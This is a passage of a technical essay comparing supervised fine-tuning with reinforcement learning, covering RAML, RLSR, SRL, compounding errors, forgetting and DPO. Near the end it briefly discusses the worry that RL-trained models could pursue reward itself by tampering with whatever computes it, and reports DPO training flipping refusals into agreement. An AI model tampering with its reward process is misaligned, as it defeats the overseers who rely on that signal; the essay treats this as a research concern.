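Ma and colleagues also compared RAML with plain maximum likelihood on exact matches, which are what the delta reward pays for.

| Task | Graded score, likelihood | Graded score, RAML | Exact match, likelihood | Exact match, RAML |
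|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names in text (F1) | 84.9 | 86.0 | 78.8% | 80.1% |
| Parsing sentences (correct links) | 90.7 | 91.1 | 39.9% | 39.4% |
| German–English translation (BLEU) | 27.7 | 28.8 | 3.79% | 3.35% |

RAML scored higher than maximum likelihood on every graded metric, but maximum likelihood produced more exact matches in parsing and translation. The differences in exact matches are small, but they are in the direction the theory predicts for those two tasks. Both translation models matched the reference in fewer than 4% of cases, so exact match is a poor measure of translation quality.

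### Random noise as a reward

Developers sometimes add noise to demonstrations simply to prevent overfitting. In one version, they replace each token with probability $\gamma$ by a random token, drawn according to how common it is in the corpus. Tan and colleagues show that this too fits their framework. For a demonstration of $T$ tokens, a response of the same length that differs from it in $k$ places gets the reward

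$$R(y\mid y^*) = \log\left(\gamma^{k}\,(1-\gamma)^{T-k}\prod_{\text{changed tokens}} u(y_t)\right)$$

where $u$ is a token's frequency in the corpus. A response of any other length gets minus infinity. With three tokens and $\gamma = 0.1$, the unchanged demonstration has a reward of −0.3. Replacing one token by a word with frequency 0.01 lowers the reward to −7.1.

The expression in the brackets is the probability that the noise turns the demonstration into $y$. The reward is therefore $\log q$ again, and the framework returns $q$. We can write any change to a dataset as a change of reward in this way, even if nobody had a goal in mind. We therefore learn very little about the goal of a training method from being able to write it as reward maximisation. Random replacement doesn't favour words that make sense, and a RAML reward based on edits is only slightly better, since a good paraphrase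 may need more edits than a sentence with the opposite meaning.

### Rewards for similarity to the demonstration

Recent methods keep the demonstrations but let the model write its own responses, rewarding each one for its similarity to the demonstration. *RLSR* (2025), by Wang, Wong and Belkin, is the most direct replacement for SFT. The model generates eight responses to each prompt. A separate embedding model converts each response and the demonstration into vectors, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between them, which is close to 1 for texts with similar meaning. A response gets a penalty of −1 if it repeats a passage that is longer than both 100 characters and a tenth of the demonstration.

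Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 100,000 examples from the Infinity dataset using SFT, RLSR, or SFT followed by RLSR. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's responses with those of a baseline model, its win rate was 21.0% after SFT, 26.3% after RLSR and 30.7% after both. Across three models and two datasets, RLSR with a small embedding model beat SFT on between 9 and 16 of 18 standard benchmarks.

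RLSR won on many of those benchmarks because SFT made the model worse. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B scored 33.0% before fine-tuning, 32.7% after RLSR on the Tulu dataset and 23.1% after SFT. RLSR also sometimes failed to match improvements from SFT. Qwen2.5-7B's score on the HumanEval coding test rose from 56.7% to 65.2% with SFT on Tulu and stayed at 56.7% with RLSR. The SFT runs also used different software and a learning rate 10 to 30 times as high, so the reward wasn't the only difference between the two methods' runs. The AlpacaEval gains are harder to explain by RLSR preserving old abilities, since the original model is poor at following instructions.

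*Supervised Reinforcement Learning* applies a similarity reward to single steps of a solution. The method, SRL, splits an expert's solution into steps and gives the model the problem along with the expert's steps so far. The model first reasons freely and then writes the next step. Only that step earns a reward,

$$R = \frac{2M}{T}$$

where $T$ is the combined length of the model's step and the expert's, and $M$ is the total length of the passages that match. Output in the wrong format gets −1. GRPO then trains the model on these rewards.

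The formula compares only the text of the steps, so it can score a wrong step above a correct one. If the expert's step is "x = 2" and the comparison runs character by character, the wrong step "x = 3" scores 0.8 and the correct step "2 = x" scores 0.6. Longer steps make such reversals less likely but don't rule them out.

Even so, the method did well in a test where SFT failed. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 1,000 hard maths problems with solutions by DeepSeek R1, and averaged the model's scores over four competition-level benchmarks.

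| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6 |
| SFT on R1's full reasoning | 16.6 |
| RL, reward for the final answer | 24.5 |
| RL, similarity to the whole solution | 25.9 |
| RL, similarity step by step (SRL) | 27.6 |
| SRL, then reward for the final answer | 28.3 |

Similarity to the whole solution is the closest of these to a softened delta reward, and it added only 1.3 points to the original model's score. Splitting the solution into steps added another 1.7. The gain also depended on leaving out prompts whose sampled responses all scored about the same. Without that filter, SRL's average was 24.7, practically the same as before training.

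SRL also raised the share of real software issues that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct could fix when given the right files, from 5.8% to 14.8%. An SFT model trained from the same base reached 8.4%, but it came from an earlier project with different training data, so the comparison is less controlled than the one in maths.

Unlike SFT, RLSR and SRL give partial credit and train on the model's own responses. RAML gave partial credit but learned from edited demonstrations, so its gains can't come from the model's own samples. The obvious control for RLSR and SRL would be to train on the model's own responses with an exact-match reward, but no response would ever match such long solutions.

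## Testing it with sampled responses

An RL algorithm can't sum over every possible response, so it estimates its gradient from responses the model produces. When only an exact copy of the target response gets a reward, this estimate is correct on average but useless in practice.

### The chance of reproducing the demonstration

Suppose a demonstration has 50 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.8. The whole response then has probability $p = 0.8^{50} \approx 0.000014$, so the model reproduces it about once in 70,000 samples.

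The importance-weight identity expresses the SFT gradient as an average over the policy's own responses. To estimate that average from one sample, we record $g/p$ if the sample matches the demonstration and 0 if it doesn't, where $g$ is any one component of the SFT gradient. The expected value is $p \times g/p = g$, as it should be. The expected square is $p \times (g/p)^2 = g^2/p$, so the variance relative to the square of the mean is

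$$\frac{g^2/p - g^2}{g^2} = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

In the example, this is about 70,000. Averaging $N$ samples divides it by $N$, so a standard error of 10% requires about seven million samples for one update on one demonstration. With 10,000 samples, there is an 87% chance that none matches, which makes the estimate zero. If exactly one matches, the estimate is seven times too large.

Dropping the importance weight doesn't help. With the plain delta reward, each sample contributes $g$ or 0, so the mean is much smaller but the relative variance is exactly the same. Subtracting a baseline of 1 only lowers the weight of a match from 70,065 to 70,064, and almost all of the variance remains.

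SFT does not have this problem because the only response that contributes to the sum is the demonstrator's, which is already in the dataset. SFT computes that response's gradient directly, whereas RL would have to find the response by sampling.

Sampling becomes practical if the model draws one token at a time, starting each time from the demonstrated text. Each draw then matches the demonstrated token with probability 0.8, and the relative variance is 0.25. One-Token Rollout, a variant of SFT that Jiang and colleagues describe in their survey, takes a similar approach. It treats each token as a complete one-step response and uses the demonstrated token as the reward.

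### Whose text the model continues

The importance-weight identity also holds for single tokens, but sampling one token at a time works only because the demonstration supplies the text before each token. Li and colleagues warn that "an on-policy action expectation does not imply on-policy trajectories".

In the 50-token example, the model's own response still matches the demonstration 11% of the time after 10 tokens and 1.2% of the time after 20. SFT therefore trains the 21st token in a context the model would rarely reach by itself, and gives no direct training on the contexts it reaches the other 98.8% of the time.

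In their survey *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate two things that determine what a model writes: which prefixes it reaches and which token it generates after each one. They call training on-policy if the current model produced the responses and off-policy if the responses came from elsewhere. By that definition, SFT on demonstrations is off-policy, however we rewrite its per-token gradient.

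### Whether small errors compound

The classical worry about learning from someone else's contexts comes from *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010), which studied programs that learn to act by copying an expert. Such a program's early actions determine the situations it faces later, so its test situations differ from its training situations.

Suppose the imitator makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ at each step while it is still on the expert's path. In the worst case, a mistake takes it somewhere unfamiliar, and it then gets every remaining step wrong. A first mistake at step $t$ of $T$ costs $T-t+1$ mistakes, so the expected total is at most

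$$\epsilon\,\big(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1\big) = \epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and 50 steps, this gives 1.3 mistakes, compared with 0.05 if the mistakes stayed isolated. With 500 steps it gives 125, compared with 0.5. Ross and Bagnell proved a bound that also grows with the square of the number of steps. They proposed training methods in which the learner gradually takes over from the expert during episodes of interaction, and these methods improved performance in two video games.

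In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) applied the argument to text by treating teacher forcing as behaviour cloning, the RL term for plain supervised imitation. They bounded its total error between $T\epsilon$, where mistakes don't lead to further mistakes, and $T^2\epsilon$, where they do so as much as possible. To see where generated text falls in this range, they had the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 continue Wikipedia passages and measured its error against a fine-tuned copy of GPT-2 that stood in for the human writers. The accumulated error grew almost quadratically with length. Greedy decoding produced 61% more error than it would have without accumulation, and ordinary sampling 39% more. Perplexity, the usual measure of a language model's fit, doesn't capture this because it averages the error per token on human-written contexts. GPT-2 is small and old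 by current standards, so the size of the effect may not carry over to newer models.

Foster, Block and Misra, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, reply that the quadratic growth isn't inherent in imitation. They consider an expert that always responds in the same way, and a reward that is never negative and adds up to at most $R$ over a whole response. For text, the core of their argument fits on one line. The policy earns at least what it gets for reproducing the demonstration, so

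$$r(x,y^*) - J(\theta) \;\le\; R\,\big(1-\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)\big) \;\le\; -R\,\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$$

The left side is the policy's shortfall compared with the demonstrator. The middle is $R$ times one minus the expected delta reward, and the right side is $R$ times the SFT loss. So a policy with a high expected delta reward does nearly as well as the demonstrator on *every* reward of this kind. The delta reward is a worst-case reward because any departure from the demonstration counts as a complete failure. I think this is the best justification for using it.

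The response length doesn't appear in the inequality because the model and the demonstrator share the same context until they first disagree. One can therefore compute the probability of any disagreement using only the demonstrated prefixes, which are the ones SFT trains on.

This doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell. The SFT loss for a response is a sum over its tokens, so if the loss per token stays at $\epsilon$, the total is $T\epsilon$. If the reward can also reach 1 at every step, then $R = T$ and the bound is $T^2\epsilon$ again. What Foster and colleagues add is a result about learning. If the set of possible policies $\Pi$ is finite and includes the expert, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of $n$ demonstrations, the policy with the lowest log loss has a shortfall of at most

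$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The total loss therefore falls as the dataset grows, not only the loss per token. The guarantee depends on length only through $R$ and $\log|\Pi|$, and $\log|\Pi|$ needn't grow with length if the model uses the same weights at every step, as a transformer does.

| Growth of the bound with response length | Same weights at every step | Separate weights for each step |
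|---|---|---|
| Total reward has a fixed limit | None | Linear |
| Reward of up to 1 at every step | Linear | Quadratic |

The result also depends on the log loss. Foster and colleagues show that when the loss only counts mistakes, both steps of the older argument are tight in general, so the quadratic growth can occur in behaviour cloning.

In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall stayed flat or fell slightly as the task got longer. Small-scale tests on text generation showed mostly the same pattern, though less clearly.

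Two of the conditions are doubtful for language models. A small model can't represent everything that a much larger one does, so the set of policies may not include the demonstrator. People also vary their answers, and the bound on the shortfall then shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. If every step can earn a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the length, unless a single odd step never changes the expected outcome much. Foster and colleagues prove that under the same general assumptions, even a learner that can ask the expert for corrections does no better. They still think that instability in plain imitation and benefits from interaction probably occur in practice, and that current theory is too coarse to explain them.

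The guarantee is also weak for a poorly fitted model. In the 50-token example, it allows a shortfall of 99.999% of $R$. Most departures from a demonstration do far less harm than that, because a response can be good without copying the demonstration. A model can also write "that was wrong" and start again, which Ross and Bagnell's worst-case argument doesn't account for.

### SFT on the model's own successes

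An SFT update is a policy-gradient update in one setting. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) consider a model that generates responses, a checker that discards the wrong ones, and SFT on the rest. They state in Proposition 1 that this SFT update points in the same direction as the REINFORCE update with a reward of 1 for valid responses and 0 for invalid ones.

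The proof is short. Suppose the model generates $N$ responses and $N_+$ of them are valid. REINFORCE adds up the log-probability gradients of the valid responses and divides by $N$, while SFT adds up the same gradients and divides by $N_+$. Hence

$$\widehat{\nabla_\theta J} = -\frac{N_+}{N}\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

With 4 valid responses out of 16, the REINFORCE update is a quarter of the SFT update. A larger learning rate would make up the difference.

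Fine-tuning on filtered samples needs no delta reward, because the reward is for validity and many different responses can earn it. It also needs no importance weight, because the samples already come from the policy. The procedure that produces the SFT data has already done the sampling part of RL, and its filter has applied the reward.

With several prompts, the equality holds only if SFT pools all the valid responses, so that a prompt with eight successes counts eight times as much as a prompt with one. Averaging over each prompt's valid responses first gives MaxRL's weighting instead. More importantly, the equality holds only for the first update. After that, the responses come from an older policy, and REINFORCE would need fresh ones. Continuing SFT on the old responses moves the model towards reproducing that particular dataset.

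Proposition 2 covers a dataset that mixes the current model's valid responses with valid responses from another source, such as earlier versions of the model. If a fraction $\lambda$ comes from the other source, whose distribution is $\pi_\beta$, Corrêa and colleagues derive an "effective reward" for valid responses. Let $\rho$ be the other source's probability for a response divided by the current model's. Up to a constant factor, the effective reward is

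$$(1-\lambda) + \lambda\rho$$

For $\lambda = 0$ this is constant, and the update is ordinary REINFORCE. If all the data come from a demonstrator who always gives the same response, the formula becomes $1/\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$, the importance weight. Between these two cases, the effective reward changes as the model learns. For example, if the old model gave a valid response probability 0.01 and the current model gives it 0.0001, the ratio is 100, and it shrinks as training raises the response's probability. Proposition 3 goes too far in concluding from this that SFT on valid responses, old and new together, is a special case of REINFORCE, because REINFORCE uses a reward that doesn't depend on the policy.

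The formula also leaves out a constant. It should multiply $\rho$ by the current model's success rate divided by the other source's, because filtering divides each source's probabilities by its own success rate. If these rates are 5% and 50% respectively, the second term should be a tenth of what the formula gives.

The paper's experiments go well beyond a single on-policy step. Corrêa and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B 1,000 planning problems in each of three domains. For each new generation, they fine-tuned the original model for two epochs on the valid solutions from all generations so far, keeping only the shortest plan for each problem. The table gives the average number of problems solved.

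| Domain | Original model | Fifth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (rearranging stacks of blocks) | 52.0 | 154.0 |
| Rovers (planning for Mars robots) | 41.0 | 205.6 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes to their goals) | 32.6 | 96.6 |

Without the checker, the fifth generation solved only 79.3 Blocksworld problems, even though its training set had more than ten times as many responses. So the filter matters a great deal, as one would expect if it works as a reward. But old data, repeated passes and the preference for short plans all make the procedure differ from REINFORCE, so its success is no evidence for the proposition. The researchers also counted successes on the same problems the model had trained on.

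### Whether on-policy training gives better models

The best-known comparison is by Chu and colleagues, whose navigation experiment heavily favoured RL. They found the same pattern in a card game where the model has to make 24 from four cards. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. RL improved performance under the new rule and SFT reduced it.

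That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sampling from the model, because several other things changed too. The RL runs rewarded correct answers rather than copies, they started from a model that had already been through SFT, and the model received feedback on its attempts and could revise them. Hou and colleagues also found that SFT could generalise as well as RL once it had comparable data.

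*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* makes a much more carefully controlled comparison, though for learning from preferences rather than demonstrations. Developers usually fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of responses, then train the policy on that reward with RL. They can instead fit the policy directly to the same choices, with a method such as DPO. The paper proves that both methods produce the same policies if the optimisation is exact and the reward model and policy can express exactly the same set of rewards. With a reference model, the proof also requires that the policy class contain the ideal solutions. Passing the data through a reward model can lose information about what people prefer, and sampling from the policy can't add any.

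In practice, offline and online training gave different results. The researchers trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the same loss and settings for both. Offline training used the human-labelled pairs. For online training, the model generated 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the same human-labelled pairs ranked them, and the best and worst became the new training pair. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' summaries with human-written ones.

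| Training of the 1.4-billion-parameter model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2% |
| SFT, then offline DPO | 49.7% |
| SFT, then offline DPO for two epochs | 52.2% |
| SFT, then online DPO | 56.1% |
| SFT, then offline DPO, then online DPO | 59.3% |

A 2.8-billion-parameter model also did better with online training from the SFT model (60.8%) than with offline training (54.9%).

The researchers tested whether on-policy samples are valuable in themselves, whether offline training strays too far from the reference model, and whether the online problem is easier to optimise. They also tested whether reward models benefit from a wider range of data or generalise better to unfamiliar responses. They found evidence against each as the whole explanation, but granted that they are hard to rule out completely.

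The remaining explanation is that judging a summary is easier than writing one, so a fairly simple reward model can learn people's preferences from limited data. RL then searches only the policies that are best for some simple reward, a much smaller set than all the policies the network could represent. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the policy was about as good at picking the best of several summaries as one the same size as the policy.

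They then removed the difference in difficulty in two ways. For two-word summaries, online training raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In the other test, the reward was word overlap with a reference summary that the model wasn't given, and the score went from 0.354 to 0.352. Compounding errors would also explain the first result, since errors have little chance to compound over two words, but not the second, where the summaries were of normal length.

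A delta reward is an extreme version of the word-overlap test. A reward model would have to store the demonstration to check whether a response equals it, and a model that stores the demonstration can also write it. If this explanation is right, RL helps when the reward is simpler than the responses being scored, so RL on a delta reward would have no advantage over SFT even if the sampling problem were solved.

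On-policy training also works poorly when the model rarely succeeds. Zhao and colleagues point out that outside responses can expose a model to behaviour it wouldn't yet reliably produce on its own. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, RL will almost never sample a success to learn from, while SFT can learn from a single written solution.

### Forgetting

Fine-tuning on a new task often makes a model worse at old ones. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much models forget under SFT and RL. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For RL they used GRPO with a reward of 0 or 1 and no KL penalty. Because the result depends on settings such as the learning rate, they trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs each could reach between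 learning the new task and keeping old abilities. As the RL models improved on the new task, their scores on unrelated tests hardly changed. For the same improvement, the SFT models' scores on those tests fell sharply, especially when the new task was maths.

Unlike SFT, RL here trains on the model's own responses and also learns from wrong ones by lowering their probability. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the science task to separate the effects of these two differences.

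| | Learns from correct responses only | Learns from correct and incorrect responses |
|---|---|---|
| Current model's own responses | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Fixed responses from elsewhere | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce is SFT on the model's own correct answers, the same case that Corrêa and colleagues analyse. It behaved like GRPO, while SimPO, which learns offline from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, behaved like SFT. This suggests that whether the responses came from the model itself mattered more than whether training included wrong answers. Although it covers only one task, the experiment contradicts Lai and colleagues (2025), who proposed that RL forgets less because it learns from negative examples.

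Forgetting tracked the KL divergence between the original model and the fine-tuned one, measured on prompts from the new task. This divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across methods in a small image-classification experiment, and 71% with language models. The classifier had to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even digit. SFT used one arbitrary choice of correct labels, while RL could settle on any correct labels.

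Off-policy data didn't always do worse. For the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate which correct labels were closest to the original model's predictions. Models trained with SFT on those labels forgot less than models trained with RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL. So the forgetting came from the distribution that the data trained the model towards, and a suitable dataset can avoid it.

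They also offer a theoretical reason why RL stays close to the starting model. Suppose a model gives probability 0.3 to a correct answer A, 0.1 to another correct answer B, and 0.6 to a wrong answer C. Keeping only the correct samples gives A 0.75 and B 0.25. This distribution has a KL divergence from the model, KL(new ‖ model), of 0.92, the smallest of any distribution that is always correct. Fitting a dataset that demonstrates only B requires a divergence of 2.30. They prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradient converges to the closest policy that always succeeds.

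The proof treats training as a series of exact projections, but plain gradient ascent can end up at a different solution. If each answer has its own logit, A's logit initially rises three times as fast as B's. As training continues indefinitely, A's probability approaches 1 and the divergence from the original model approaches 1.20. RL still ends up closer to the original model than SFT on B does, but it doesn't find the closest solution.

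SFT doesn't always cause forgetting. In 2026 Li and colleagues fine-tuned three pretrained models on 100,000 maths solutions with LoRA, which trains small adapters and leaves the original weights frozen. Average scores on three general tests rose after ordinary SFT, from 25.7% to 31.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, from 39.3% to 41.0% for the 7B version and from 43.9% to 48.2% for Qwen3-4B-Base. These models had not yet learned to follow instructions, so they may simply have become better at answering in the expected form. Shenfeld and colleagues started from a model that could already follow instructions, so it had more existing skills to lose. Li and colleagues didn't run RL for comparison, so their result doesn't test whether RL forgets less than SFT.

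### Whether SFT counts as reinforcement learning

People on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, have disputed whether SFT counts as RL. Those who say it doesn't point to credit assignment over time. In RL, an action may lead to a reward only much later, so the algorithm has to work out which earlier actions contributed to the reward. SFT doesn't have this problem because it gives every token its own target.

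Suppose a demonstration has two tokens, and the model gives the first probability 0.5 and, after that token, gives the second probability 0.1. The SFT update to the first token's logit is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. The update from the expected delta reward is $0.5 \times 0.1 \times (1-0.5) = 0.025$. If the second token's probability rises to 0.9, the SFT update to the first stays at 0.5, but the delta-reward update rises to 0.225. Under the delta reward, the first token gets more credit when the model is more likely to complete the demonstration. Taking the logarithm of the expected delta reward gives the SFT objective, but it also turns the product of probabilities into a sum, so the first token's update no longer depends on the second token's probability.

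Those who consider supervised fine-tuning a special case of reward maximisation can answer that the time steps are optional. If a whole response is treated as a single action, as in much of the algebra above, there is no delay between action and reward. Simple forms of RL for language models don't assign credit to individual tokens either. REINFORCE with one reward at the end multiplies every token's gradient by the same number, and over many samples the tokens that tend to lead to success become more likely.

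That last point favours the first side when the data are human demonstrations, and the second when they are the model's own successes. A filter on complete responses keeps an early token only if the whole response passes, so the token's consequences affect the update. With a fixed demonstration, nothing the model does later affects which tokens it learns. It therefore seems most useful to count repeated sampling, filtering and fine-tuning as a form of RL, but not SFT on fixed demonstrations.

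The label matters to people in AI safety partly because they worry that RL could produce models that pursue reward itself, for instance by tampering with whatever computes it. The delta-reward derivation gives no reason to expect this of SFT, because the reward exists only in the analysis. The training code doesn't compute it, so there is no reward process to tamper with, and the model doesn't observe it. We also can't infer what goes on inside a model from a perfect score, since a lookup table that stores every demonstration would earn one too.

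The derivation doesn't show that SFT is safe, either. Demonstrations of someone pursuing a goal can train a model to act the same way on new prompts, where the delta reward isn't defined. When people select among a model's own responses, their preferences act as a real reward, even if nobody has written it down. Corrêa and colleagues argue that this already happens when users publish the outputs they like and developers train the next model on text from the web. They warn that this reward, which reflects whatever makes people share a response, could conflict with a model's safety training.

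## How the argument relates to preference learning with DPO

In the delta-reward argument, we choose a reward and work out which policy maximises it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same relationship in reverse, starting from a policy and working out which reward it would maximise. DPO trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another model has chosen the better one. Some researchers have used DPO's mathematics to argue that SFT also learns a reward, which is a different claim from SFT maximising a reward chosen beforehand.

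### From comparisons to a loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the KL-penalised objective, whose best policy is the reference model reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of that policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\star(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. We can compute $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ for any policy $\pi_\theta$, and that policy is the best one for $\hat r_\theta$.

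In the earlier example, the reference model gave A probability 0.2 and B 0.8, the rewards were 1 and 0, and with $\beta = 1$ the best policy gave A 0.405 and B 0.595. The implicit rewards are therefore $\log(0.405/0.2) = 0.70$ for A and $\log(0.595/0.8) = -0.30$ for B. Both are $\log Z = 0.30$ below the original rewards. Adding the same constant to every response's reward changes neither the best policy nor the preferences between responses, so DPO can ignore $\log Z$.

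The next step is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which relates rewards to choices. If $y_w$ is the response that someone chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected, the probability of that choice is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. In RL from human feedback (RLHF), developers use this formula to fit the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues instead substituted the expression for the reward in terms of the policy. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for text, since it is a sum over all responses, but it appears in both rewards and cancels. Minimising the NLL of people's choices then gives the DPO loss for one pair:

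$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

DPO training uses no reward model or new samples, but it needs a reference model, usually the result of SFT. If no suitable one exists, Rafailov and colleagues make one by running SFT on the chosen responses.

### SFT on one response minus SFT on the other

The DPO update for a pair, which is minus the gradient of the loss, is

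$$\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big]$$

The bracket contains the SFT update for the chosen response minus the SFT update for the rejected one. The factor in front is $\beta$ times the probability, under the implicit rewards, that the rejected response is preferred. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the factor is $\beta/2$. When the chosen response's implicit reward is higher by 3, the factor is $0.047\beta$. Rafailov and colleagues found that a model could degenerate without this weighting.

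*Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2026) uses demonstrations as the chosen responses and the model's own attempts as the rejected ones. It describes the update as weighted SFT plus REINFORCE with a negative reward. That reward is minus the factor above, so it changes with the policy, as the $1/\pi_\theta$ weight did.

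In this setting, DPO starts even closer to SFT than their description suggests. At the first update, every pair has the same factor, $\beta/2$. The gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the policy's own samples, so the rejected responses contribute nothing on average, and the expected update is $\beta/2$ times the SFT update. The factors differ only later, growing for rejected responses that have become more likely than they were under the reference model, and shrinking as the demonstration becomes more likely. This shrinking limits overfitting, which Yan, Schwing and Wang wanted because they had only 128 demonstrations, alongside ordinary RL on thousands of maths problems with known answers. Their method beat several others that had the same 128 demonstrations.

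### A delta reward with a KL penalty

DPO's starting objective also accepts a delta reward. Let the reward be $R$ for the demonstration and 0 for everything else, and write $p_0$ for $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^*\mid x)$. The best policy gives the demonstration probability

$$\pi_\star(y^*\mid x) = \frac{p_0\,e^{R/\beta}}{p_0\,e^{R/\beta} + 1 - p_0}$$

The log-odds of the demonstration rise by $R/\beta$. If its starting probability is $p_0 = 0.01$, its new probability is 0.60 at $R/\beta = 5$ and 0.996 at $R/\beta = 10$. A 200-token demonstration with a starting probability of $10^{-60}$ would need $R/\beta = 138$ to reach even odds.

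For any positive $\beta$, the probability stays below 1. It approaches 1 as $\beta$ goes to zero, and SFT on one demonstration reaches the same value if training runs to convergence. SFT therefore has the same best policy as the KL-penalised objective in the limit where the penalty disappears.

In practice developers stop SFT long before convergence, but stopping early is not in general equivalent to choosing a positive $\beta$. Suppose the earlier policy gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.01, 0.69 and 0.30, and A is the demonstration. One SFT step of size 1 changes these to 0.045, 0.58 and 0.37. The best policy under the KL penalty with A at 0.045 has B at 0.67 and C at 0.29, because the penalty preserves the relative odds of responses with equal rewards. The SFT step changes those odds because it lowers B's logit more than C's, since B was more likely.

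### Ranking the demonstration above every other response

A preference loss can equal the SFT loss exactly, but only under special conditions. Rafailov and colleagues extend DPO from pairs to rankings with the Plackett–Luce model, in which the chance that a response comes first in a set is proportional to $e^{r}$. Let the set contain every possible response up to some maximum length, and suppose we know only that the demonstration came first. With implicit rewards, the probability of this is

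$$\frac{\left(\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^*\mid x)\right)^{\beta}}{\sum_y\left(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right)^{\beta}}$$

If $\beta = 1$ and the reference model is uniform, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancels and the denominator becomes the sum of all the policy's probabilities, which is 1. This leaves $\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$, whose negative logarithm is the SFT loss.

It isn't possible to list every response, but random samples from the reference model can stand in for them. If the demonstration is ranked first in a set with $K$ such samples, and $\beta = 1$, the same averaging argument shows that the expected first update is $K/(K+1)$ times the SFT update. One rejected sample gives half the SFT update, and nine give 90% of it. Ordinary preference data usually has only one rejected response, and it isn't a random sample, because someone judged it to be the worse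 of two.

### Chosen responses that become less likely

With only one rejected response, the DPO loss depends on the gap between the two log-probabilities, not their levels. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses both start with a log-probability of −10, and training moves them to −12 and −20. With $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.37. But the chosen response is now about seven times less likely, and its SFT loss has risen from 10 to 12. The probability that both responses lost must have gone to responses outside the pair.

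If every response has its own logit, the DPO update raises the chosen response's logit, lowers the rejected one's and leaves the rest unchanged, so the chosen response always becomes more likely. Any decline in its probability must therefore come from parameters that several responses share.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, and they produced it with a single prompt and one-token answers. The table shows the largest drop during training, averaged over ten prompts.

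| Model | Training preference | Probability of preferred token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |

Losing probability to another spelling of the same answer is harmless, but a switch from "No" to "Yes" is harmful. The switch tends to occur when the two answers in the preference pair have similar meanings.

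A simplified model shows why. Suppose one number in the model's internal state represents agreement, and raising it by 1 changes the logit of "Yes" by +1, of "No" by −1 and of "Never", the stronger refusal, by −2. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" raises this number, because that lowers the logit of "Never" more than that of "No". If "Yes", "No" and "Never" start with probabilities 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, raising the number by 2 changes them to 0.86, 0.13 and 0.001. "No" is now 126 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times, but the model now usually answers "Yes". Razin and colleagues derive the general version, in which the update moves the internal state along the difference between the two tokens' output vectors. If the vectors are similar, what they have in common cancels out.

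For longer responses, they propose a similarity score that uses the model's internal vectors at every token. They tested it by training models on subsets of a preference dataset that had different scores. Subsets with higher scores always produced larger declines in the probability of the chosen responses, and subsets with low scores made those responses more likely. The number of edits between the two responses, which earlier researchers had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict the declines.

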